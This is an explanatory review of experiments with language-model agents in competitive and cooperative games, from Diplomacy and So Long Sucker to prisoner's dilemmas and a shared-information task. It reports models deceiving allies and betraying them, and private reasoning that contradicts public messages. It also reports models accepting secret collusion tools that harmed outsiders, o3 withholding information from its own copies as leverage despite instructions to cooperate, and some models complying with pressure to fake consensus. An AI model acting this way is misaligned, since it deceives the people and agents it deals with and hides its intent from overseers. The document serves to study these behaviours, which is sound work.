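where *a*ⱼ is the number of attacks on player *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of negotiations started with *j*, and each sum covers all opponents. A player who negotiates four times with Blue and three times with Green, then attacks Green once and Red six times, gets 1 − 1/13 = 0.92. The models averaged 0.93. However, players can attack as often as they like but can start only one conversation a turn, which pushes the score up. Someone who talked to Blue three times and attacked Blue twelve times, with no other contacts, would still score 0.75.

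In one published game, an alliance survived one betrayal and ended in another. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow as well. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, restored the alliance and used Blue's support until turn 17, when Yellow attacked Blue and won.

### What the winning prompts changed

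O'Neill and colleagues then changed how one player negotiated while the others played as before, testing each change from the same 162 starting positions. A player who could not negotiate won 12.3% of games, compared with 22.2% normally. The other changes were short additions to the prompt.

| Added instruction | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
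| Keep one partner throughout | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Propose deals that favour you | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask others for armies | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The player won most often when given a one-sentence instruction to use deception when necessary to convince others that actions benefiting the player were also in their interest. Deception rose about fourfold, but the player still kept most of its agreements and reached deals as often as before. It seems to have gained more from persuading others to help than from breaking agreements.

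Asking for armies worked almost as well. The player that did so deceived others and broke agreements about as often as a normal player, so winning more often did not require more betrayal. It received promises of support about twice as often per deal.

The player who stuck with one partner was the most reliable and won less often, as one would expect in a race to finish first. But the drop could easily be chance (*p* = 0.10, meaning a drop this large would occur about one time in ten if the instruction had no effect). The evidence for the gains is stronger but not conclusive. The increase from 22.2% to 32.7% had a *p* of 0.017, while a strict correction for testing five changes would require *p* to be below 0.01. The changes in deception and promise-keeping are much clearer.

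The advantage also depends on the other players not following the same instruction. One player wins each game, so if all four followed it, their win rates would average 25% whatever the instruction was.

### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed *So Long Sucker* so that players need partners to get far but cannot share a victory. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) describe the original version, in which four players each start with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player adds a chip to a pile or starts a new one, then chooses who plays next, within certain limits. If a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player with that colour captures the pile, discards at least one of its chips and may keep the rest. A player who has to move but has no chips is out unless somebody donates one. The last player left wins, even without any chips.

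Players may make public deals, but nothing enforces them. In one of De Carufel and Jerade's examples, Yellow is running out of chips. Red asks Yellow to play a blue chip on an empty pile and give Red the next turn. Red can then capture a different pile, and it promises to give Yellow a yellow chip from it. Red needs Yellow's help to make the capture, but Yellow has to act first. Red will already have the pile when it is time to hand over the chip, although it may want Yellow's help again later.

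A later version from Hofstra University gives one point to the first player eliminated, two to the second, three to the third and four to the winner. The game is still zero-sum, but the scoring now gives a player who cannot win a reason to aim for second place. This could lead to "strong second" deals like those Diplomacy players made under webDiplomacy's former scoring system.

In January 2026, a developer ran the game with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The self-published report, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, covers 162 games and describes how Gemini repeatedly offered to hold an ally's chips in an "alliance bank" and return them later, then declared the bank closed and kept them. The report also counts 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray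 Blue, while telling Yellow, "I think we can both win if we coordinate," even though the rules allow only one winner.

But when four copies of Gemini played 16 games against one another, the alliance bank disappeared. They agreed to take turns fairly and mentioned this "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 times in the games against other models. The win condition was the same, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The report concludes that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weaker ones. But the copies may have cooperated only because they tended to make and accept the same proposals. The report also notes that each seat won about a quarter of these games, but four equally skilled players would do that whether or not they cooperated.

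The experiment is informal, and some of its figures conflict. The first report gives Gemini a 90% win rate in the longest games, while a later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* gives 70%. Weak play by the other models also makes the betrayals harder to interpret. A commenter on the developer's forum post, *So Long Sucker*, had played against Kimi K2 and reported that it kept losing track of who held which chips. Another commenter argued that winning requires betrayal but not deception, since skilled players could bargain openly over the chance of a future betrayal.

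The later version also covers 605 games in which one person faced three models, and the person won 88.4% of them. When the models captured chips, they used them against one another 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had chosen among their three opponents at random. The models would have done better to unite against the person, at least for a while. A game with one winner can give the other players a strong reason to form an alliance, but they will do so for that reason only if they recognize it.

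### The missing comparison

None of these experiments included a version of the same game in which everyone could do well. They show how models behaved when only one player could win, but not how much of that behaviour the rule caused. O'Neill and colleagues' models kept about 70% of their agreements, but without that comparison nobody can tell how many they would have kept if they could have won together.

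Comparing the games does not solve this. The Diplomacy players kept roughly half to two thirds of their promises, but they were different models playing a harder game, and the researchers counted promises differently. Mukobi and colleagues tested both kinds of rules on one map, but with an older model and unequal prompts.

Models might not lie less if they were not competing. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 agents different combinations of goals in a resource-gathering simulation, with no mention of deception in the prompts. Agents whose goals were fully aligned sent deceptive messages 28.65% of the time, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. The simulation differs from these games in many ways, but it shows that deception in a competitive game need not come from the competition.

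Researchers could use O'Neill and colleagues' game to test directly whether the race to finish first makes alliances fragile. They could keep the map, the models and the secret objectives, but run half the games for a fixed number of rounds and let everyone who controls both of their target regions at the end win. Players with different pairs of target regions could then win together, while those with the same pair would remain rivals. The prompts would differ only in the sentences that explain how to win. If the race does make alliances fragile, partners with different targets should betray each other less under the new rule, especially when one of them is close to finishing.

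## Changing payoffs and objectives in simpler games

Changing who can win a game of Diplomacy usually changes many other things, such as the length of the prompt and the number of units on the board. In games with two to four players and only a few moves, researchers can change a single number or sentence and keep everything else the same.

### One game under three objectives

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. How much a player values each outcome depends on whether they want to maximise their own score, the joint score, or their lead over the other player.

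| Player's move, other's move | Own score | Joint score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | +5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A player who wants to maximise their own score should always defect, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A player who wants to maximise the joint score should always cooperate, because the total is then 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. A player who wants the largest lead should always defect, because their lead is then 5 rather than 0 in the first case and 0 rather than −5 in the second.

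In a single round, players who care about their own score therefore act just like players who care about their lead. They differ when they expect to meet again. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and both players plan to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect from then on. A player who keeps to the plan expects 3/(1 − δ) points, while one who defects at once expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The player who keeps to the plan expects at least as many points whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

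If players only want a lead, no value of δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation keeps them level, and a player who defects first goes five points ahead. The other player can't punish this, because someone who defects in every round can never fall behind. Scoring players by their lead is the two-player case of the relative scoring that would remove the reward for disarming in Welfare Diplomacy.

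### Instructions to cooperate or deceive

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) kept the payoffs fixed and changed the players' instructions. In an open-source game, each player writes a short program that makes the moves. Each program can read the other's code before it plays, so a threat to retaliate is visible in advance, and the program will carry it out.

Kimi K2 wrote all the programs. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which each player could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Every player's goal was to maximise its final score. Some had no further instructions. Others had to pursue the goal as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. A third group was allowed to mislead the opponent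 wherever it helped.

Besides the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they used the *Coin Game*, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for collecting a coin of either colour, but loses two when the opponent takes a coin of the player's own colour. Ignoring later consequences, a player who cares only about their own score should value both colours equally. A player who cares about the joint score should leave the opponent's coins alone, because taking one lowers the total by a point. A player who wants to be ahead should prefer the opponent's coins, because each improves their relative score by three points instead of one.

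In both games, all three kinds of player generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The self-interested and deceptive players exploited these opponents, but only moderately. Deceptive players tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any regularity, yet they did not score much more than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which each type grew more common when it earned more than average. In the Coin Game, purely self-interested players took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up with only cooperative or only deceptive players, depending on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation lasted there because a simple program can protect it. Many of the programs came to resemble *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.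 A similar strategy for the Coin Game is harder to write because it has to track positions and coins.

These differences come from the instructions, since the payoffs were the same for everyone. The instructions changed what players were willing to do for points, but even the cooperative players were trying to maximise their own scores, so the experiment does not show how they would have played for the joint score. It also used only one model.

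### Changing the size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes language models' choices.

Their prisoner's dilemma uses penalties, which players try to keep low. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player receives 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played ten-round games against copies of themselves, with prompts in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The players could not communicate.

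| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

All five models changed their behaviour, but in different ways. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. Because some of these changes cancelled out, the average across the five models moved by only 15.4 percentage points.

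A player that cares about something besides the penalties may have a good reason to respond to the stakes. Suppose that betraying a partner feels as bad to a player as one penalty point. In a single round at a scale of 0.1, defecting saves at most 0.4 points, so this player cooperates. At a scale of 10, defecting saves at least 20 points, so the player defects. A fixed dislike of betrayal should therefore make cooperation less common as the stakes rise. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the stakes rose, so this explanation does not fit them.

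Han and colleagues also gave each player one line of character description, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when they had the selfish line. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated over 20 percentage points more with the cooperative line, as one would expect, but Qwen3 still cooperated 68 points more with the selfish one. The game's story is a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogator, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

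Replacing Welfare Points with shares of a 1,000-point pot changes the size of the numbers as well as the incentive. This matters when comparing scoring rules because Grok's cooperation varied by 64 percentage points when only the size changed. Researchers could separate the two effects by running each rule at several scales. Three of the five models are small, inexpensive versions, so the largest models may vary less.

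### Secret partnerships in two games

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied alliances more directly, in two games for four players.

In *Liar's Bar*, players take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, and the game goes on until one player is left. In *Cleanup*, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples stop growing if the nearby river becomes too polluted, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing them for five steps.

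The researchers offered players either a private message channel or private strategic hints. In Liar's Bar, the hint was that partners should not challenge each other. A player who accepted the tool had to choose a partner, and it worked only if the partner accepted too.

When the offer described the two tools, a channel and hints, as secret and unfair, ten of twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but they accepted between 49% and 100% of offers that described the same tools neutrally. In a later test with tools described as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never accepted the hints. Both models accepted every neutral offer.

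Every acceptance rate that Zeng and Rudzicz attribute to a named game comes from Liar's Bar, so these figures do not show whether competition made the tools more attractive. They also changed the objective by removing the instruction to maximise survival and points, while keeping the rules and scoring. The eight open models accepted as often as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell from 100% to 24% for the hints and to 68% for the channel. The objective therefore mattered for some models, but most were willing to form a secret partnership without being told to maximise anything.

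To study the partnerships' effects, the researchers had four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, play series of games. They compared scores before and after two of the models received a tool.

| Game and tool | Partners' average score, before → after | Outsiders' average score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 → 31.80 | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 → 21.89 | 2.36 → 3.08 |
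| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The outsiders lost almost everything in the shared-resource game but nothing in the competitive one, Liar's Bar. In Liar's Bar, the partners used the channel to reveal their cards and promise not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their scores tripled. The game's scoring is not zero-sum, although Zeng and Rudzicz call the game purely competitive. For instance, a player who empties their hand without being challenged gets two points, and nobody else loses points.

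They argue that the outsiders were still harmed, because the outsiders averaged 3.06 points with the channel open and 3.89 over the same stretch of games without it. But these outsiders were already behind before the channel opened, when they averaged 2.99.

The scoring also gave the partners little reason to betray each other. The last survivor gets three points for finishing first and the runner-up gets two, a small difference for players who averaged almost 32 points a game. An eliminated player loses another two points, but even that is minor compared with what a partner's silence was worth. A solo victory in Diplomacy gives players a much stronger reason to turn on an ally.

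In Cleanup, the partners zapped about as often as before, while the outsiders almost stopped cleaning, zapping and scoring. The partners had probably stopped zapping each other and aimed at the outsiders instead. With the channel, this cut the four players' combined score in half. It did not help the partners either, since the same two models averaged 5.96 points over the same stretch without the tool. But their lead over the outsiders grew from 1.25 points to 5.55. They played as if they wanted to finish ahead, though that may not have been their aim.

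With only three runs per condition and such small models, this result may just reflect poor play. It does show that outsiders are not safe in a game where everyone can do well if an alliance can attack them. The two games differ in their moves as well as their incentives, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to scoring alone.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Another way to change incentives is to add a rule that makes cooperation worthwhile for players who care only about themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such rules, called mechanisms, in four games.

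- **Prisoner's dilemma:** each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If not, both receive the lower price, with $2 added for the player who named it and $2 taken from the other.
- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they do, and 4 if neither does. If the investor's partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing.
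- **Public goods game:** each of three players may contribute one point, which gives half a point to everyone, including the contributor.

In all of these, players who reason only about a single round end up with the uncooperative outcome. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism can change that.

With *repetition*, the same two players meet again after each round with probability 0.8. If both cooperate until somebody defects, each expects 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 points and then expects 4 more from mutual defection, for a total of 7.

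With *reputation*, players meet a new partner every round and can see that partner's record. The threat is the same, but other players have to carry it out. In one version, players see only the partner's own recent games. In the other, they also see the histories of the players the partner faced, which can help them tell someone who cheated from someone who was punishing a cheater.

With *mediation*, players may let a mediator decide for them, following a plan that is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If Ann delegates, Ben gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by playing for himself. If Ann defects on her own, Ben gets 1 point by delegating, which is the most he could get. Ben therefore never does worse by delegating.

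In a *contract*, players agree to payments that depend on their moves. If any defector must pay the other player 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If both players defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1 point, but a player who cooperated instead would receive 2 points in compensation.

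In the experiment, the models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player made a proposal, all of them voted, and the winning proposal applied if players chose to use it.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that these mechanisms can support any outcome that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The resulting equilibria are subgame-perfect, so players would still want to carry out their threats. The disarmament proofs for Welfare Diplomacy do not guarantee this. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not establish which outcome real players will reach.

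The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The scores below are averages over the four games, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

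| Added rule | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with further histories | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half its decisions outside the public goods game and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. When successful models spread, GPT-4o disappeared from the population and the average score fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the spread of successful models raised the average score to nearly 1, because models that cooperated effectively now earned more than those that did not.

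Contracts worked best in the mixed population, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have helped them. Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it could have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

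Reputation worked poorly because a good record brought no reward. The models usually defected against partners who had defected in the previous round, as the theory requires. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to cooperate more under reputation when another round was less likely, even though that weakens the incentive to cooperate. Under repetition, changing the probability of another round made little difference. Together with Han and colleagues' results, this suggests that models can ignore a change that matters to a rational player and react to one that does not.

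A GPT-5.2 judge sorted the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Self-interest was the most common, and the judge almost never found competitiveness, meaning a wish to beat the others. This fits the instructions, which never mentioned gaining a lead over other players. Phelps and Russell (2025), whom Tewolde and colleagues cite, prompted GPT models to be competitive, altruistic, cooperative or selfish, which comes closer to testing the third objective in the payoff table.

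If players did care only about their lead, these mechanisms would give them no reason to cooperate. The proof requires an outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, and no such outcome exists in a two-player race for the lead. Ann and Ben could sign the contract above, but they would finish level with or without it.

### From small games to alliances

Repetition is the mechanism most like an ordinary alliance, and the models' success with it makes it plausible that they can also keep an agreement in a longer game. However, losing a centre in Diplomacy leaves the victim weaker afterwards, while a defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma does not. Welfare Diplomacy also has a known final year, whereas the chance of another round in CoopEval stays the same.

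Reputation may be a better guide than repetition to how Diplomacy's seven powers play, because each power has to judge possible allies partly by how they treated others. The models had trouble with reputation, so their success with repetition may not carry over to Diplomacy. However, Diplomacy players can ask each other why an alliance ended, which the players in CoopEval could not do.

Mediators and contracts were the most effective, but both need someone to enforce the result, and Diplomacy has no enforcer. Researchers could add enforcement to Welfare Diplomacy. For example, players could sign a contract that gives the points from any captured centre to its former owner. In the Fall 1903 position, Turkey would then gain nothing by taking Russia's empty centres, so Russia could disarm safely without asking anyone to fight for it.

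Such a contract would have to cover all seven players in Diplomacy. Most of CoopEval's games have two players, and in its three-player game a contribution helps everyone equally, so two players cannot team up by helping only each other. An alliance in Diplomacy usually excludes some players, and a contract between only its members could help them shut out the rest, as it did in Hughes and colleagues' game *Gifting*.

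## What these scores say about cooperative capability

An agent that scores well under welfare rules has kept the peace with the players it met. It may have done so through skill, or it may simply be peaceful and have met nobody who took advantage of it.

### Capability and disposition

Mukobi and colleagues distinguish cooperative capability from a cooperative disposition, which is a tendency to choose cooperative actions. Cooperative capabilities include designing a contract that both sides have reason to honour and settling a dispute over which of several good agreements to choose. An agent can have the disposition without these skills. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) similarly separates how much agents want to cooperate from whether they have what they need to do so.

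An agent can also be too cooperative. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes a negotiation scenario in which the agent can err by refusing to coordinate or by making substantive concessions to keep the partnership working. Playing as Austria, GPT-4 made the second mistake when it responded to Russia's capture of Budapest by disbanding a fleet.

These qualities are hard to tell apart, as an example with three invented agents shows. The agents play on the six-player toy board from the disarmament proofs, where each player can hold two centres and the game lasts ten years.

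- The *pacifist* disarms in the first Winter and never rearms.
- The *guard* disarms at the same time, but rearms if anyone attacks and helps the others take back enough centres to cancel the attacker's gain.
- The *raider* works out what the others will do and attacks whenever that would raise its own score.

Six pacifists and six guards would play identical games, move for move, and score 20 points each.

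Suppose a raider replaces one of the pacifists. In the first Winter it keeps its unit and builds another, so it scores nothing that year. Each year after that, it takes both centres from another opponent. With two units to maintain, it scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 points in years 2 to 5. In year 6 it takes the last two centres, disbands both units and collects 12 points a year until the game ends, for a total of 80.

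Against five guards, the same attack would earn the raider at most 20 points. The raider would therefore disarm with everyone else, and nobody could tell it from a guard.

| Players | Outcome | Points over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Six pacifists | Peace | 20 each |
| Six guards | Peace | 20 each |
| One raider, five pacifists | The raider takes every centre | Raider 80, pacifists 2 to 10 each |
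| One raider, five guards | Peace, because attacking does not pay | 20 each |
| Six raiders | Depends on what they expect of one another | 20 each if they deter one another, 11 each if they all stay armed until the last Winter |

Researchers therefore need to test agents against a defector to distinguish pacifists from guards, and against a group of defenceless players to distinguish guards from raiders. Self-play reveals raiders only if they fail to deter one another from attacking.

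Even when a test includes a defector, it shows what an agent does, not what it is able to do. A pacifist agent that loses all its centres may not know how to defend them, or may know how but be unwilling. If it defends them well when instructed to, it already had the skill.

Instructions can also lead a model to use a skill harmfully. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) compared seven models' behavior under benign instructions and under pressure, using ten scenarios about civic discussion. Subtle pressure to leave things out raised the models' scores for enabling manipulation by 1.17 points on a five-point scale and lowered their scores for preserving dissent by 1.67. When openly pressured to present a false consensus, some models refused or redirected the request, while several open-weight models complied. This is a pilot study with only ten scenarios, but the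 shift under subtle pressure was nearly the same across models.

### How the measure of welfare changes the result

Suppose seven players score three points a year each. In another game, six players score four each and the seventh scores nothing.

| Yearly points | Total | Lowest score | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven players at 3 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Six players at 4, one at 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
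| Six players at 4, one at 1 | 25 | 1 | 3.28 |

By total points, the second game went better than the first, even if six players achieved this by dividing the seventh player's centres among themselves. Root Nash welfare ranks the first game above the second. But it does not always favour equality, because it ranks the third game above the first. The order changes when the seventh player's score passes about 0.53 points a year.

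The choice between total points and root Nash welfare matters just as much on the toy board. When the raider conquers five pacifists, the total falls only from 120 to 110 points because the centres still earn points for their new owner, but root Nash welfare falls from 2 to 0.82.

In its general form, Nash welfare multiplies the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement:

*w* = (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

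Mukobi and colleagues set every *d* to zero, which credits players with points they could have had without cooperating. On the toy board, each player earns one point a year by staying armed, 1.1 by waiting until the last Winter to disarm, and two by disarming in year 1. With *d* at zero, waiting looks more than half as good as disarming in year 1, but measured from the one point a year that players get by staying armed, it is only a tenth as good.

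### Why welfare and exploitability belong together

The pacifists' exploitability is at least 60 points, because a raider scores 80 against them instead of 20. If six players never disarm, and occupy the centres of anyone who does, they score only 10 points each, but a deviator can gain just one point against them, by disbanding in the last Winter when nobody has time to respond.

Exploitability alone would make these armed players look far better than the pacifists and almost as good as the guards, although they get half the guards' points. Welfare alone would not distinguish the pacifists from the guards. Only the guards combine 20 points each with an exploitability of zero. GPT-4, which had the highest welfare of the 2023 models but did not punish attackers, was closer to the pacifists.

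The pair of scores is still not enough to identify raiders, because six raiders who deter one another also score 20 points each, and no single player can gain by attacking them.

### Agents among unfamiliar partners

Self-play doesn't test how an agent treats players unlike itself. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in a contest held in late 2024, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments and with many kinds of partner, and focus on goals that benefit both sides.

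Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the teams could change only the software around the model, such as an agent's memory and how it reasoned through a situation.

The agents acted in text-based stories run by a simulator called Concordia. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, village elders negotiated an alliance against bandits, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A program acting as game master decided what happened after each action. Teams practised on public versions, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 versions the teams had not seen.

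In *resident* scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group and met a few players with a different strategy. In *visitor* scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others' way of cooperating. An agent that never fights and one that fights only to defend the group would do equally well as visitors among peaceful players, but as residents they would respond differently to an attacker. Some test scenarios included such uncooperative players.

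Smith and colleagues based each agent's score on its own results, rescaled so that 0 was the worst possible and 1 the best. These scores can measure cooperation because most scenarios were designed so that an agent would do well only by finding gains for both sides. An agent willing to exploit others would also cooperate in those scenarios to raise its own score, so the scores are better evidence of an agent's ability to cooperate than of its disposition to do so.

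The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline agent. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only 14 scenarios, other differences between the scenarios could account for part of this gap. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill that distinguishes a guard from a pacifist.

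The agents' ranking changed depending on which agents played together. Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their wins and losses against one another. The agent that came first on the unseen scenarios had a rating of 1588. When the five best agents and the baseline played together, that agent finished last with 1433, and the agent that had been fourth came first. Three other ranking methods also put the new winner first, but they placed the former leader fourth of the six.

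Gemma 2 is an old model and sometimes failed to produce usable answers, so the average score is a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. The change in ranking is also a reason not to judge any agent by its results with just one set of partners.

### When helping costs nothing

In most of these games, an agent that refuses to cooperate may be protecting itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which agents don't have that reason to refuse. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and the sender keeps a copy.

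A completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Sending information earns nothing and costs nothing, but the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. An agent that follows these instructions should send whatever information the others ask for.

With perfect play, agents request everything they need in one round and submit their tasks in the next, which gives 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this plan completed 204, because some agents already held pieces they needed later.

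Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, then used a program to automate one side of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents had to decide whether to answer them. When the program answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, % of perfect play | With automatic requests | With automatic answers |
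|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, since it almost matched perfect play when the program guaranteed that others would help. But it completed few of them when its copies had to help one another. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but were bad at asking for what they needed.

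The models' private notes support the view that o3 withheld information on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip".

The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini, although Yadav and colleagues place it in the same group. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. Its output fell by about two thirds when the program made its requests for it, which should have helped, and it left many tasks unsubmitted although it had all the pieces. The number of requests may have been more than it could handle. With automatic requests, o3 also submitted fewer than half the tasks it could have completed, so withholding may not explain its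 whole shortfall either.

Paying o3 agents $1,000 for each piece they shared raised their output from 34 tasks to 100. Explicitly telling GPT-5-mini agents to request everything, send what others ask for and submit immediately raised their output from 79 tasks to 157. Those instructions covered both sharing and how to work, so we can't tell from the improvement whether GPT-5-mini had lacked the willingness to share or an understanding of how to do the task.

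Across the eight models, general ability was almost uncorrelated with output (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly reports that models from different companies had become alike in competitive skill but still differed in how much they cooperated. The newest models in that study completed only one trial per condition, so its estimates for each of them are imprecise.

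### Objections to the scores

**Models may follow the wording instead of the incentives.** In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a line calling the player selfish made some models cooperate more, so wording can affect behavior in ways the payoffs don't explain. But cooperative wording doesn't guarantee cooperation. o3 bargained with its own copies even after reading that it should cooperate.

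In Welfare Diplomacy, researchers could keep the peaceful wording but award points for centres without deducting any for units. Disarming would then earn nothing, so an agent that followed the incentives would keep its units. An agent that still disarmed would probably be responding to the peaceful wording.

**Cooperation may be collusion.** Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a way to measure the difference between the two. Within a game, researchers can compare the points of players outside an alliance with what those same players score when no alliance forms. In Zeng and Rudzicz's apple-collecting game, this comparison would have revealed a secret partnership that left the outsiders with almost nothing.

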